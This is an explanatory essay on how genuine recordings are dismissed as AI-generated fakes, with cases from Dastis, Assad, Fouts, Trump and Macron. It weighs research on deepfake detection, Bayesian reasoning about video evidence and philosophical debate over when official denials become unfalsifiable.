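# Real Footage Dismissed as AI, Official Denials and the Power to Verify Events

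## What does it mean to dismiss a real recording as AI?

An AI dismissal is a claim that people should disregard what a recording shows because artificial intelligence made it. The claim is sometimes true, and a candidate can rightly call a fabricated video of themselves AI. But a candidate in a real video can say the same thing, and viewers at home usually can't tell whether the claim is true.

Synthetic media means images, audio or video that a generative AI model has made or substantially altered, often from a short written request. Most of it is harmless. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person or event falsely and could pass as a genuine recording. The tools are now cheap. *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announced a Google video model in November that makes 15-second clips at a price 30% lower than before. *Google Releases Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (gen-ai.news, 2026)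 gives the new rate as $0.07 per second, so a full clip costs about a dollar.

Generated videos can also fool people. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave nine video generators the first frames of real clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies, then asked reviewers which videos were real. The reviewers recognised only 52.9% of the clips from closed-source generators (those whose makers keep the model private) as generated, and only 40.7% of those from one such generator, Seedance 2.0.

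### Three harms

Cheap, convincing fakes can do damage by leading people to believe them, disbelieve real recordings, or stop trusting recordings altogether.

The familiar worry is that people will believe a fake. *Deep Fakes*, by the American law professors Chesney and Citron (2018), opens with an example. In a video, Emma González, a student who survived the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, tore up a paper target. Someone altered the image so that she seemed to be tearing up the US Constitution. Many people believed it, although the original had circulated widely and was easy to check.

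Disbelief in a real recording is a different kind of harm, and it is the main subject here. It can occur without anyone generating a fake, as long as the audience knows fakes are possible and someone suggests the recording might be one.

General distrust is broader and vaguer than the dismissal of a particular recording. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, estimates that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, from October 2026. A viewer who believes that estimate might disregard all footage, even if nobody has denied any of it. Another viewer may trust nearly everything on the evening news and reject only the one clip that embarrasses a favourite politician.

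The practical reason to distinguish these harms is that reducing one can worsen another. Warnings about deepfakes should make people harder to fool, but they also make a false denial sound more reasonable. Likewise, setting a detector to catch more fakes normally makes it flag more genuine clips.

### The liar's dividend

Chesney and Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gains by falsely calling true evidence fake, which is possible because the public knows that fakes exist. The idea was already circulating before they developed it into an argument. In April 2018, three months before they posted their draft, an NPR report on WBGO (2018) observed that voice-faking software would let public figures dismiss real audio as fake.

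When genuine video supports an accusation, the accused can denounce it as a deepfake. The public has learned from news stories and well-meant warnings that software can fake video convincingly, but it has no way to confine its scepticism to the fakes. Chesney and Citron conclude that the liar's dividend "flows, perversely, in proportion to success in educating the public". They expect ordinary bias to add to the effect, because anyone who would rather not believe the video now has a respectable excuse. They note that the accused could instead forge a recording that appears to contradict the charge, but consider this riskier because someone may expose the forgery.

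How much of this should one accept? The claim about education seems to me-too-neat if it covers every kind of education.

Teaching people to spot AI-generated video can make them more accurate, or it can just make them more willing to call any video fake, which helps a liar dismiss real footage. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured both accuracy and the tendency to say "fake". In the study, 973 American adults each watched 18 short silent videos of everyday scenes, half of them AI-generated and half real. They judged 62.5% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Those who rated their own AI literacy highly were more overconfident. But people who were too certain of their individual judgments tended to call videos real, the opposite of what a liar would want. However, none of the videos showed anyone accused of wrongdoing, and participants didn't hear anyone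 deny that the footage was real.

Chesney and Citron made a prediction but ran no experiments. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, later tested false denials on more than 15,000 Americans. They found that the denials helped politicians against written reports of scandals but mostly failed against video.

### Three denials from 2017

The tactic is older than the technology. Three public figures used it in 2017, before generative AI could have produced the evidence against them.

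On 22 October 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, gave the BBC an interview about Catalonia's independence referendum three weeks earlier, when Spanish police had used force at polling stations. Dastis said that many of the pictures of police violence "have been proven to be fake pictures". When the interviewer, Andrew Marr, pressed him, he said only that some were. DFRLab checked the images in *#ElectionWatch* (2017) and found that he was partly right. A video that one Twitter user captioned as police attacking Catalan voters came from a general strike in 2012, and someone had pasted a huge Catalan flag into a photograph of demonstrators. But many of the dramatic images were authentic, and Catalan News' *Police violence in Catalonia is 'fake news', says Spanish minister* (2017) reported the Catalan government's count of 1,066 people who sought medical care.

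DFRLab declined to call Dastis's statement false, but objected that it cast doubt on the genuine evidence along with the rest. The word "many" helps cast that doubt because it doesn't identify any picture that a journalist could check.

Bashar al-Assad, then president of Syria, disputed testimony as well as images. *Assad dismisses Amnesty report on mass hangings* records that in February 2017 Amnesty International alleged mass hangings at Saydnaya military prison, based on interviews with 84 witnesses. There was no recording of the hangings. In the interview that WFAE's *'Yahoo News' Reporter Interviews Syrian President Bashar Al-Assad* (2017) excerpts, Assad complained that the report lacked "concrete evidence" and added, "You can forge anything these days." The interviewer also had photographs of bodies from one of Assad's prisons and an FBI report that found them genuine. According to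 Time, Assad answered that the FBI's word was not evidence for anyone. He rejected the witnesses' accounts as mere testimony and the photographs because photographs can be forged. Almost eight years later, after the regime fell in December 2024, Misbar (2024) reported new first-hand accounts that supported the photographs.

Jim Fouts, the mayor of Warren, Michigan, came closest to the modern form. The press obtained secret recordings in which a voice like his insulted disabled children, Black people and women. *Warren Mayor Jim Fouts still denies it's his voice* (Hutchinson, 2017) reported that March that Fouts called the evidence a "manufactured, engineered tape" and suggested that someone might have made it with Adobe software. Adobe did have a voice-mimicking program, VoCo, but WUTC (2018) described it as still in the early stages of development a year later. Neavling (2017) reported an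 expert's view that faking the recordings would cost six figures, if the technology existed at all.

Ed Primeau, a forensic examiner, authenticated the first tape. The person who made it handed over the complete original, and Primeau found no alteration after studying the sound and the metadata, the technical information a device stores with a file. ClickOnDetroit noted that the source had not supplied originals of the later tapes, so examiners could analyze only the voice.

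Fouts still kept up the denial. In 2019 he told a reporter that there was no "legitimate issue" until somebody admitted to taping him, though who made the recordings has no bearing on whose voice is on them. Neavling reports that Fouts refused under oath that August to say whether the recordings were authentic, and won a fourth term in November. The denial was not necessarily why he won. Michigan Public's *Warren Mayor Jim Fouts, under fire for comments, could be re-elected* (2019) attributed his earlier margins largely to older, white residents who cared less about offensive remarks than about having a mayor they could call about garbage problems.

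Fouts needed his audience to believe that forgery was possible, whether or not it was. In 2017 that took some goodwill, but it takes much less when anyone can buy a convincing fake for a dollar.

### Who calls a recording fake

Dastis, Assad and Fouts all spoke for themselves or their governments, and the accused official is the obvious person to suspect of a false denial. An official who denies his own recorded words also knows whether he said them, so he is either telling the truth or lying, and is rarely mistaken. The liar's dividend, strictly defined, applies to this kind of denial.

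Political opponents of whoever shares the footage can also discredit it. After the Catalan referendum, the left-wing leader Pablo Iglesias posted four images of the police operation, and the website okdiario.com accused him of manipulating reality with them. DFRLab found that the images appeared to be genuine. The website had taken no part in the police operation and may have believed what it published, but the accusation still benefited the police.

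Ordinary viewers can dismiss a real recording as AI without any political motive. In the study by Xue and colleagues, participants mistook real videos for AI about as often as they mistook AI videos for real, which implies that they took roughly a third of the real videos for AI, though they had been told to expect fakes.

Some verdicts come from automated tools, chiefly detectors that score a file for signs of AI generation. Their errors are persuasive because a detector has no stake in the dispute. Liang and colleagues tested seven conventional detectors on their crisis videos and measured AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real clip. Random guessing would score 50%. The detectors averaged between 43.9% and 57.3%, depending on which generator had made the fakes, compared with 67.6% to 98.6% on older public test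 sets. An "AI" verdict from such a tool is therefore close to worthless on footage of this kind, even though a screenshot of it looks like proof.

These sources call for different responses. A court can put an official under oath, as happened to Fouts, and an editor can ask a rival website for its evidence. Neither remedy does much about large numbers of viewers who are sincerely mistaken. An official may also be able to deny a recording without saying anything false, by citing a detector's score or the doubts people are already voicing online.

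### Why recordings mattered to people without standing

A person or institution has epistemic authority when others accept its word as settling what is true. A coroner has it on causes of death. In most countries, police forces and ministries have far more of it than the people they arrest.

Suppose a protester says that an officer hit her and the ministry denies it. A stranger who was not there has to decide whom to trust, and the ministry has a press office and an official report. A video would let the stranger see the blow without first deciding whether the protester is honest. Chesney and Citron mention Arab Spring protesters who spread videos and photographs of police torture. They also describe how distribution changed. Twenty-five years before they wrote, a handful of media organisations decided what reached a large audience. Later, a voter in Catalonia with a phone and a social media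 account could contradict a foreign minister before a worldwide audience.

Recordings never entirely removed the need for trust. The 2012 strike video was real footage with a false caption, and viewers had to rely on somebody to say when and where it was filmed. Still, recordings required much less trust than testimony alone, as shown by how easily Assad dismissed 84 witnesses with the words "It means nothing".

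When an AI dismissal succeeds, the stranger must again judge the footage by how much she trusts the person who filmed it, and the ministry is better known than that person. Chesney and Citron concluded that when people lose faith in what they see and hear, power flows to those whose opinions are most prominent, and authorities gain. This is the weakest step in their argument, because it assumes that people who doubt the video will believe the minister. They may believe neither and turn to a newspaper, a forensic laboratory or their own party.

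## How much evidence does a recording still give once it could have been faked?

A video is still evidence for someone who trusts neither the ministry nor the protester, but the chance that it was faked makes it weaker. If it is only slightly weaker, an official who dismisses real footage as AI gives viewers little reason to doubt it, but if it is much weaker, viewers have good reason to doubt the footage even when the official is lying.

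Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, argued in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that deepfakes reduce the information videos carry to their viewers. He used a comparison with snakes, which Harris (2022) explains in *Real Fakes*. Coral snakes are venomous and have bright bands, and some harmless king snakes look much the same. Where only coral snakes live, the bands are an excellent sign of venom. Once king snakes move in, a banded snake may well be harmless, although the coral snakes haven't changed. Similarly, a real video of a minister taking a bribe is unchanged when a company releases a video generator, but a viewer who can't tell real from generated now has less reason to believe it.

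Fallis takes his measure of information from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022) write it out as the probability of getting a signal if what it indicates is true, divided by the probability of getting the same signal if it is false. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means the signal is useless as evidence, because it would turn up just as often either way.

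The ratio also depends on who is looking. Harris points out that a king snake confuses a novice but not a snake expert. Similarly, a clip may yield a high ratio for a forensic examiner with the original file but give very little evidence to a viewer with a compressed copy.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence should move someone's belief. In its simplest form it uses odds:

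odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose the stranger thinks, before seeing any footage, that there is a one in five chance that the officer hit the protester. Those are odds of 1 to 4. She then watches a video of the blow. If such a video is 100 times likelier to exist when the blow happened than when it didn't, her odds become 100 to 4, or 25 to 1, and she should be 96% sure. Now suppose fakes have become so easy to make that the video is only 5 times likelier to exist when the blow happened. Her odds after watching the same video become 5 to 4, and she should be only 56% sure.

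Fakes can weaken real footage as evidence without being common. Suppose that if the officer hit the protester, there is an even chance that somebody films it and posts the clip, and that if he didn't, there is a 1 in 200 chance that a convincing fake appears anyway. Such a video is then 100 times as likely to appear if he hit the protester as if he didn't. If the chance of a fake rises to 1 in 10, that ratio falls to 5. The real video then loses most of its power to persuade a careful person, even though no convincing fake would appear in nine out of ten cases where the officer didn't hit the protester.

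These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the true ones. But even a likelihood ratio of 5 took the stranger from 20% to 56%, a large change for one clip, so "you can't trust video any more" is too strong.

A strong video can settle an argument between people who began with different views of the police, but a weak one mostly leaves them divided by their politics. Suppose a government supporter starts out 5% sure that the officer hit her, and a critic starts out 50% sure. With a ratio of 100, the supporter ends at 84% and the critic at 99%, so they more or less agree. With a ratio of 5, they end at 21% and 83%, which is further apart in percentage points than before they watched, even though neither has made a mistake.

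Bayes' rule describes how far evidence should shift a belief, but viewers don't actually do the calculation. In *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, Sorell (2022) challenges Fallis partly on this ground, arguing that what makes visual misinformation believable is complicated and need not be its technical quality.

### Who would have faked this event?

The denominator of the likelihood ratio is the probability that this particular video would exist if the event had not happened. It depends on whether anyone had the means and the motive to fake this event. The existence of other fakes has little effect on it.

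Harris gives the example of an eccentric billionaire who spends his life building fake barn fronts in sealed underground bunkers. The world would then contain a great many fake barns, but a driver looking at a barn in an ordinary field would have no more reason to doubt it than before. Harris argues similarly that pornographic deepfakes, which made up the vast majority of deepfakes when he wrote, do little to weaken the evidence from a video of a politician giving a speech.

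Counting the fakes in circulation can also understate the threat. In another of Harris's cases, a politician really does use a slur on camera. Opponents were about to make a deepfake of the same politician using a slur, but dropped the plan when the genuine clip surfaced. No relevant fake exists, yet viewers could very easily have been watching one. The mere possibility of a fake isn't enough to create a threat, since anyone can lie and people still learn from each other all the time. Harris concludes that the threat comes from the propensity of convincing, relevant fakes to appear, which depends mostly on what people can do and want to do. A video of a politician uttering a slur is easier to doubt than one of the same politician uttering a platitude because, although both are equally easy to generate, hardly anyone wants to fake a platitude.

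Holiday videos therefore lose little of their value as evidence, while recordings that embarrass powerful people lose more because somebody would like to fake them. That makes powerful people harder to hold accountable. The high cost of faking used to make such recordings more credible. When an expert said that faking the Jim Fouts tapes would cost six figures, that was decent evidence that they were real, since few people would spend that much to embarrass the mayor of Warren, Michigan. If a fake costs a dollar, a mild grudge is enough reason to make one. Harris also allows that automated systems might one day produce fakes regardless of subject, in which case even recordings of platitudes would be somewhat suspect.

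Means and motive also help to separate reasonable doubts from empty ones. In *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, Dashti (2026) proposes a rule of this kind for the International Criminal Court, under which a party that wants extra scrutiny of a video would have to give a concrete reason to suspect that video. The accused would not have to prove it false. The rule makes sense in Bayesian terms. Any clip could be AI-generated, and a sensible viewer has already allowed for that in the ratio, so a lawyer who says "this could be AI" gives her no new information. She would learn more from a lawyer who showed that the clip first appeared on an account known for hoaxes.

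However, an ordinary viewer has to guess the ratio and may guess badly. Someone who has heard that half of popular online content is fake may assume that every clip is as likely to be fake as real, including clips nobody had any reason to forge. Matthews (2023), in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, worries that any loss of trust will itself weaken the justification that videos give. A politician can benefit from the liar's dividend just by getting people to use a lower ratio than the facts support.

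Some viewers will believe the real video anyway, but Fallis thinks their belief may no longer be justified. In an interview with Northeastern University, he asked whether deepfakes cause false beliefs, prevent true ones, and leave people with true beliefs that aren't justified. If the stranger at 56% decides to believe the protester, she is correct, but she has more or less guessed.

### Recordings keep speakers honest

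Regina Rini, a philosopher at York University, thinks the damage also spreads to events that nobody filmed. *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (Rini, 2020) starts from the fact that most of what anyone knows about public life comes from what other people say. Recordings serve as a backstop for that testimony, and she thinks they do this in two ways.

Recordings sometimes disprove an official denial directly. For months in 1974, Richard Nixon and his aides denied that he had known about the Watergate cover-up. Then he had to hand over a June 1972 tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry, and he resigned within weeks. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, denied sexually harassing a reporter, but she had recorded him on her phone. Fukuda answered that he couldn't tell whether the voice was his, because he only heard his own voice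 from inside his body. The public didn't believe him, and he soon resigned.

Rini considers the other effect more important, which is that people who know a recording might exist have a reason to tell the truth in the first place. In her best example, Donald Trump, who had just fired the FBI director James Comey, hinted on Twitter in May 2017 that he might have recorded their conversations. A month later he admitted that he had no recordings. By then, Rini argues, the hint had backfired. Comey surely knew that Nixon had bugged his own office, so he'd had good reason to describe the conversations accurately, and observers had good reason to believe him.

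Fallis's argument is about how much evidence a recording gives, while Rini's is about everything officials say. Fear of being recorded makes ordinary speech better evidence because it makes people less likely to say false things. A minister's statement that the police hit nobody is stronger evidence if he would be afraid to say it falsely. If he can dismiss any video that contradicts him, he has less to fear, so even his true statements give a careful listener less evidence.

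Rini expects that after a few of what she calls backstop crises, people will treat a recording as one more person's testimony, only as credible as the reputation of whoever made it. These crises are public disputes in which someone plausibly challenges a recording that would once have settled the matter. In her view, it makes little difference who wins.

Rini's account is persuasive, but there is little evidence for it. She suspects that false testimony has declined since recording became widespread, but she has examples rather than measurements. She calls her own claims about the consequences of backstop crises "speculative and somewhat vague". Recorders also didn't stop Fukuda from lying, at a time when every reporter carried one.

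She has a decent answer to the objection that public life survived Photoshop, which arrived decades ago. One of her replies is that photographs did lose much of their authority, but nobody minded because people could check them against video. When a photograph from 2019 seemed to show Joe Biden nibbling his wife's finger at a rally, a journalist looked for the footage. If video also loses much of its authority, there is nothing comparable to check it against.

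### Ten clips from one account

Two fairly modest pieces of other evidence can more than make up for the weight the first video lost because of fakes. Suppose the stranger who is 56% sure learns that a hospital treated the protester for a head injury that evening, which is 5 times more likely if the officer hit her. Then the owner of a shop across the street, who has never met the protester, produces security camera footage that is 10 times more likely if the officer hit her. The stranger multiplies her odds of 5 to 4 by 5 and then by 10, which gives 250 to 4, or about 98%. The government supporter who was at 21% goes to 93%.

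The multiplication is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that once we know whether the blow happened, finding one piece doesn't make the others any more likely. The hospital record and the shop's footage roughly meet this condition, because faking one would not produce the other.

Suppose an anonymous account posts ten clips of the blow, each with a ratio of 5 taken alone. Together they give little more evidence than the first clip, because someone willing to fake one is probably willing to fake ten. Given the first clip, each later one is about as likely to appear whether the account holder is a witness or a forger, so its own ratio is close to 1. Multiplying the ten fives together would give a ratio of nearly ten million, which is far too high.

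A second video from a different angle used to be stronger evidence than it is now. In 2016 a reporter said that Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, had grabbed her arm. The campaign replied that more than 100 reporters and cameras were there and none had captured it. This was a fair argument, since a real incident in front of so many cameras should have been recorded. Reporters then found two videos, from different angles, that showed him doing it. Rini says the second angle was so damaging because everyone assumed that nobody could quickly fake a video to fit a newly disputed fact. She predicted that this assumption would weaken, and it has now that fakes are cheap to make. Two angles now count as two pieces of evidence only if there is reason to think that two people filmed them independently.

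It can be hard to tell whether sources depend on each other. Three newspapers that embed the same clip add no evidence unless at least one of them checked it separately. A witness may describe what she saw in the video rather than in the street. Matching scenery is weaker evidence than it seems, because a video generator can start from a frame of real footage, as in the crisis-video test described earlier. A fake video of a blow may therefore show the correct shops and weather. Denials from a minister, a police chief and a spokesman likewise count as one source if all three read from the same briefing note.

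### Did recordings ever stand on their own?

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, thinks this whole discussion rests on a false picture of the past. Rini treats watching a video as close to seeing the event, and fears that deepfakes will reduce it to being told about it. Habgood-Coote replies that watching a video was never much like seeing. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed and maintained it, whether or not she thinks about them. Someone who watches a video likewise relies on a social practice in which camera makers, editors and publishers follow certain rules and punish those who break them.

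He supports his argument with a history of faked pictures. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs of ghosts, a New York newspaper asked who could ever again trust the accuracy of a photograph. In 1871 Eugène Appert sold pictures of atrocities by the Paris Commune that he had made by posing actors and pasting other people's heads onto them. American newspapers routinely altered their pictures in the 1880s, and film-makers used toy boats for naval battles in the Spanish-American War of 1898. The technology for faking remained available, but things improved, according to the historian Andie Tucher, whom he follows here, when news photographers adopted a professional commitment to the truth and made "faker" an insult.

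This does not really answer Fallis, who claimed only that the change was one of quantity. Habgood-Coote calls it "merely quantitative", and agrees that deceptive deepfakes lower the standing of beliefs based on video. But a quantitative change can be large enough to reopen a settled question, as the fall from 96% to 56% does.

The history of misleading video limits this argument, because it affects where the ratio started. People could always mislead with a video by cutting it, staging it or giving it a false caption, as with the 2012 strike footage that circulated as Catalan police violence. If those old tricks meant that a clip from an unknown source had a ratio of about 10 rather than 100, the stranger would have been 71% sure before generative AI, and her drop to 56% would be much smaller. The ratio for an original file from a known witness surely started much higher, so such a file has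 more value as evidence to lose.

His argument against Rini is stronger. He suggests in a footnote that different people's testimonies may be able to check one another without a recording, and the arithmetic of independent evidence supports this. But his history also shows how slowly such problems can be corrected. One New York tabloid was still printing composite pictures of current events in the 1920s, some four decades after the practice he describes. Some of his reassurance is also out of date. He cites the 2022 deepfake of Volodymyr Zelensky, in which the head sat off-centre on the neck, as a sign of how hard convincing fakes are to make, but people now fail to spot many generated clips.

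Atencia-Linares and Artiga's argument has a similar problem. They accept that deepfakes reduce the information in videos but deny that this is a serious threat, because animal signals can stay reliable despite a lot of cheating. A signal stays reliable when sender and receiver want the same thing, when faking it is hard or takes a lot of resources, or when cheats are punished. In 2022 they could say that a convincing deepfake took special hardware, editing skill and a lot of time. They concede that video could lose its value as evidence if faking it became as easy as filming, and faking is now much closer to being that easy.

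They also argue that fakes are parasites. A harmless snake that looks like a coral snake gains nothing from its bands if predators stop fearing coral snakes, and likewise nobody would bother to make deepfakes if nobody trusted video. So fakes should never completely destroy the trust they depend on. This may be right about people who make fakes, but it doesn't apply to an official who dismisses real footage, because he benefits more the less people trust video.

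More recent writing has done little to settle the disagreement. Hyska presents the case for worry, which is that if viewers can't tell fakes from real videos by inspection, genuine footage loses its special standing too. In *The First Week I Fell for Political Deepfakes Twice*, Satta (2026), who studies the social side of knowledge, describes being fooled twice in one week and concludes that individual caution probably won't be enough. This supports Fallis's view of the problem and Habgood-Coote's remedy, which is to rebuild the social practices around recordings.

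Harris's practical version of this remedy is to get videos from channels with a record of being right. This is sensible, but it helps some people who film events far more than others. Rini notes that phone videos of police violence against Black Americans gave people a way to confront a public that didn't believe them. A news photographer can lose her job for faking a picture, which is a reason to believe her pictures. The protester's friend with a phone doesn't face that risk, so a careful stranger will give her clip a lower ratio until someone with a reputation vouches for it.

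## When does an official denial become unfalsifiable?

When a ministry calls a protester's video fake, outsiders can sometimes find out whether the ministry is right. They can't if it words its denial so that nothing would count against it, or if it withholds the relevant evidence.

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1930s that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" passes this test because one black swan would refute it. One of his favourite examples of a theory that fails was the psychology of Alfred Adler, who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Popper imagined a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who dies trying to save the child. An Adlerian could say that both men felt inferior, so the first needed to prove that he dared commit the crime and the second that he dared attempt the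 rescue. Because the theory fits whatever people do, it can't help predict their behaviour.

A claim can be true even if it is unfalsifiable, and many falsifiable claims are false. Nobody could ever refute "there are non-black ravens", as Popper noted, because the next raven might not be black, but a single white raven would prove it.

### "That file is also fake"

Popper's criterion is hard to apply because nobody tests a claim on its own. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment tests a hypothesis together with everything the experimenter assumes about the instruments and conditions. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but we can't tell which by logic alone. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point from physics to all beliefs. He wrote that any statement can be "held true come what may" if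 we change enough of our other beliefs.

The ministry says that no officer hit the protester. A video of a blow contradicts this only under the auxiliary assumption that the file is an unaltered recording of that street on that evening. The ministry can give up either its statement or the assumption. Calling the file fake gives up the assumption, which is not a logical mistake and may even be correct. If a second video turns up, the ministry can call that fake too.

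Astronomers have made similar moves with good results. In the 1840s Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it should be. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of that spot. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody confirmed that Vulcan existed, and in 1915 Einstein's general relativity explained the orbit without it.

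Popper's rule was to accept a change made to save a theory only if it made the theory more testable. Le Verrier's proposals of Neptune and Vulcan both met the rule because astronomers knew where to look, and so could find out that he was wrong about Vulcan. Adding, after years of failed searches, that Vulcan was invisible would have broken the rule.

Calling a video fake can also be a reasonable way for a ministry to defend a denial, because the claim can be tested. If a video of someone being struck is fake, a shop's camera facing the same spot should show no blow, and the person who posted the video should have trouble producing an original file. The ministry risks being proved wrong if it makes this claim and lets people check. But if it waits for the shop's footage and then calls that fake too, it has made its denial unfalsifiable.

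The ministry can keep calling new videos fake forever without contradicting itself, but that doesn't make its story likely. For the story to be true, each new video from an unconnected person must involve another forger, or one forger must have recruited or fooled everybody, and a listener can judge how probable that is.

### Wording and locked doors

Suppose the minister says, "Any video of an officer hitting a protester is AI." No video could refute him, because he has already said he will call it fake. If he dismisses witnesses and medical records the same way, no evidence could refute him, and Popper's complaint about unfalsifiable claims fully applies.

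Suppose a minister says, "No officer hit anyone in the custody wing on Tuesday night." Popper would call this claim falsifiable, because the wing has cameras and a few minutes of footage could prove the minister wrong. But the footage is on a ministry server, and the ministry won't release it.

An outsider can't check either claim for now, but the minister's claim about the custody wing could be disproved if the server were opened. Bashar al-Assad's denials about his prisons were largely of this kind, because his government controlled who could enter them until it fell. Moscow likewise denied responsibility for the Katyn massacre until 1990, while holding the records in its own archives.

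A court order or a leak can give people access to what is stored on a server, but neither does much about a minister who has promised to call whatever comes out a fake. Because he would deny real and fake material alike, about all anyone can do is stop treating his denials as information about which it is.

### Four conditions that protect a denial

In practice, the public can do very little against an official's denial when four conditions hold together:

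1. The official names no specific recording.
2. He extends the denial to each new piece of evidence.
3. He controls access to the place or the records that could settle the matter.
4. He loses nothing if he turns out to be wrong.

A critic then has no particular clip to check, and finding another one wouldn't disprove the denial. She can't visit the site, and even if she somehow proves her case, the official can ignore her. It is less clear whether a denial must meet all four conditions to be unfalsifiable.

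An official can maintain a denial without being vague. Jim Fouts, the Michigan mayor, went on denying a particular tape after a forensic examiner had authenticated it. Vagueness mostly helps an official avoid being contradicted by that kind of evidence, and it gives him room to retreat. The Spanish foreign minister Alfonso Dastis could go from saying "many" pictures were fake to saying some were, without retracting a claim about any particular one.

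Extending the denial to new evidence matters only if such evidence appears. In a sealed prison with no leaks, there is no second file for the official to call fake. Once footage does get out, he can hardly avoid calling it fake too, since accepting one genuine recording of the event would end his denial.

An official denial becomes unfalsifiable only when independent evidence is out of reach, but the official doesn't have to control the site himself, because evidence can also disappear with time. An hour after an officer slaps someone, the street looks just as it did before, so letting journalists in would prove nothing. Control over access does seem indispensable when an event leaves lasting damage, such as a shop burned down by rioters, because anyone walking past could see it.

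The consequences of being wrong affect what an official is willing to say, but not what evidence could refute a denial. Fouts, for example, would not repeat his denial under oath. Severe consequences don't always deter false denials, though, since Nixon risked the presidency on his.

None of the four is strictly necessary. For a denial to be unfalsifiable, the official must be ready to reject whatever evidence comes out, and any evidence too strong to reject must stay out of reach. Naming nothing and risking nothing only make this position easier to hold.

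### How much information a denial carries

Someone who can't test a denial can still weigh it as evidence, as they would a video, by using the likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule. This ratio is the probability that the official would call a recording fake if it is fake, divided by the probability that he would do so if it is real.

Suppose an official denies 95% of the fakes that embarrass him and 90% of the real recordings. The ratio of those rates is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, so his denial should raise a listener's estimate of the chance that a clip is fake from 20% to only 21%. Suppose a more scrupulous official also denies 95% of fakes, but only 5% of real recordings. Her ratio is 19, so even if she uses exactly the same words, her denial should raise the same listener's estimate from 20% to 83%.

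A listener would learn more from the unscrupulous official's silence than from his denial. He stays silent about 5% of fakes and 10% of real recordings, so his silence halves the odds that a clip is fake, and the listener's estimate of that probability falls from 20% to 11%.

Once people expect an official to deny an accusation every time, his silence looks like a confession, even if he has an innocent reason for it, so he has a reason to deny everything. Game theorists call this pooling. Speakers with something to hide and speakers with nothing to hide send the same message, so the audience can't use it to tell them apart.

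These percentages are invented, and a listener can rarely estimate the true ones, because few officials have faced enough disputed recordings to have a track record. She can look for detail instead. An official who says "It's fake, because that window doesn't open" risks being contradicted in a way that one who says only "It's fake" does not, so a liar has more reason to avoid such detail. If the detail holds up, the denial deserves more weight.

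A denial that carries almost no information can still be useful to the official. Many listeners won't know that he denies nearly everything. If they mistake him for the scrupulous official, they will jump to 83% when his statement should have moved them by only one point. His supporters may not need persuading, only something to say when a colleague shows them the video.

Denials also take up time. The newsletter article *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the witness has to defend the recording before anyone addresses what it shows, and that public attention may move elsewhere in the meantime. The weak results for denials of video in experiments by Schiff and colleagues suggest that denials don't guarantee a political gain.

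### Trump and the White House window

Around Labor Day weekend in 2025, a video spread that appeared to show someone throwing things out of an upper White House window. The Associated Press story in the Durango Herald describes a small black bag and a long white item. According to the broadcaster KION, two sources indicated that the video was real and that the objects were related to renovation work. The White House press team also seemed to confirm that the video was real when news outlets asked.

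Hours later, on 2 September, Donald Trump told reporters in the Oval Office that the video was probably AI-generated. He said he knew every window up there, and that they were sealed and weighed about 600 pounds each. He may have been sincere. Time's *Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'* (2025) reports that he had spent the Sunday and Monday at his golf club in Virginia, so he may not have known what workers were doing upstairs.

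Trump's denial could be checked because it concerned one video and he gave reasons that could turn out to be false. The public couldn't test the window themselves, and Trump faced no obvious consequences for contradicting his own staff, so two of the four conditions more or less held. But reporters had a specific clip to examine, and they made some progress in checking it.

iNFOnews.ca's *Trump says video showing items thrown from White House is AI* quotes the forensics specialist Hany Farid, who found that the structure of the building and the flags flying on it looked consistent. The same story gives a point in Trump's favour. In 2015 Michelle Obama complained on television that "The windows in our house don't open", although she could have meant that nobody was allowed to open them. The press team's earlier answer is the best evidence against him, since a press office has little reason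 to vouch for a fake video of its own building.

Trump then added, "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI." He was joking, but a listener who takes the remark even half seriously should raise her estimate of how often he would deny real footage. His next denial is then weaker evidence that the footage is fake.

### Macron and the riot images

Emmanuel Macron's October 2026 remarks were harder to check, although what he said about AI was at least partly true. On 17 October, protests over living costs turned into riots in several French cities. Xinhua's *Macron slams some foreign leaders for using France's unrest* (2026) cites official figures of at least 3,000 damaged or looted shops. Trump blamed migrants. The French agency AFP reported in AFPBB News' *マクロン氏、仏暴動を自らの選挙運動に利用する外国首脳を非難* (2026) that Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu claimed France had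 succumbed to an invasion by Islamic extremists.

Macron answered them in Doha on 21 October, complaining of "AI-generated images depicting scenes that never actually happened in France". The Associated Press report in ABC News' *Macron blasts ‘stupid’ claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026) adds that he did not specify which images he meant or how he knew they were false. AFP's report doesn't identify any either, and it mentions fake videos, whereas the Associated Press quotes him as saying "images". The French word *images* can mean photographs or footage, which may explain the difference, but readers can't tell which he meant.

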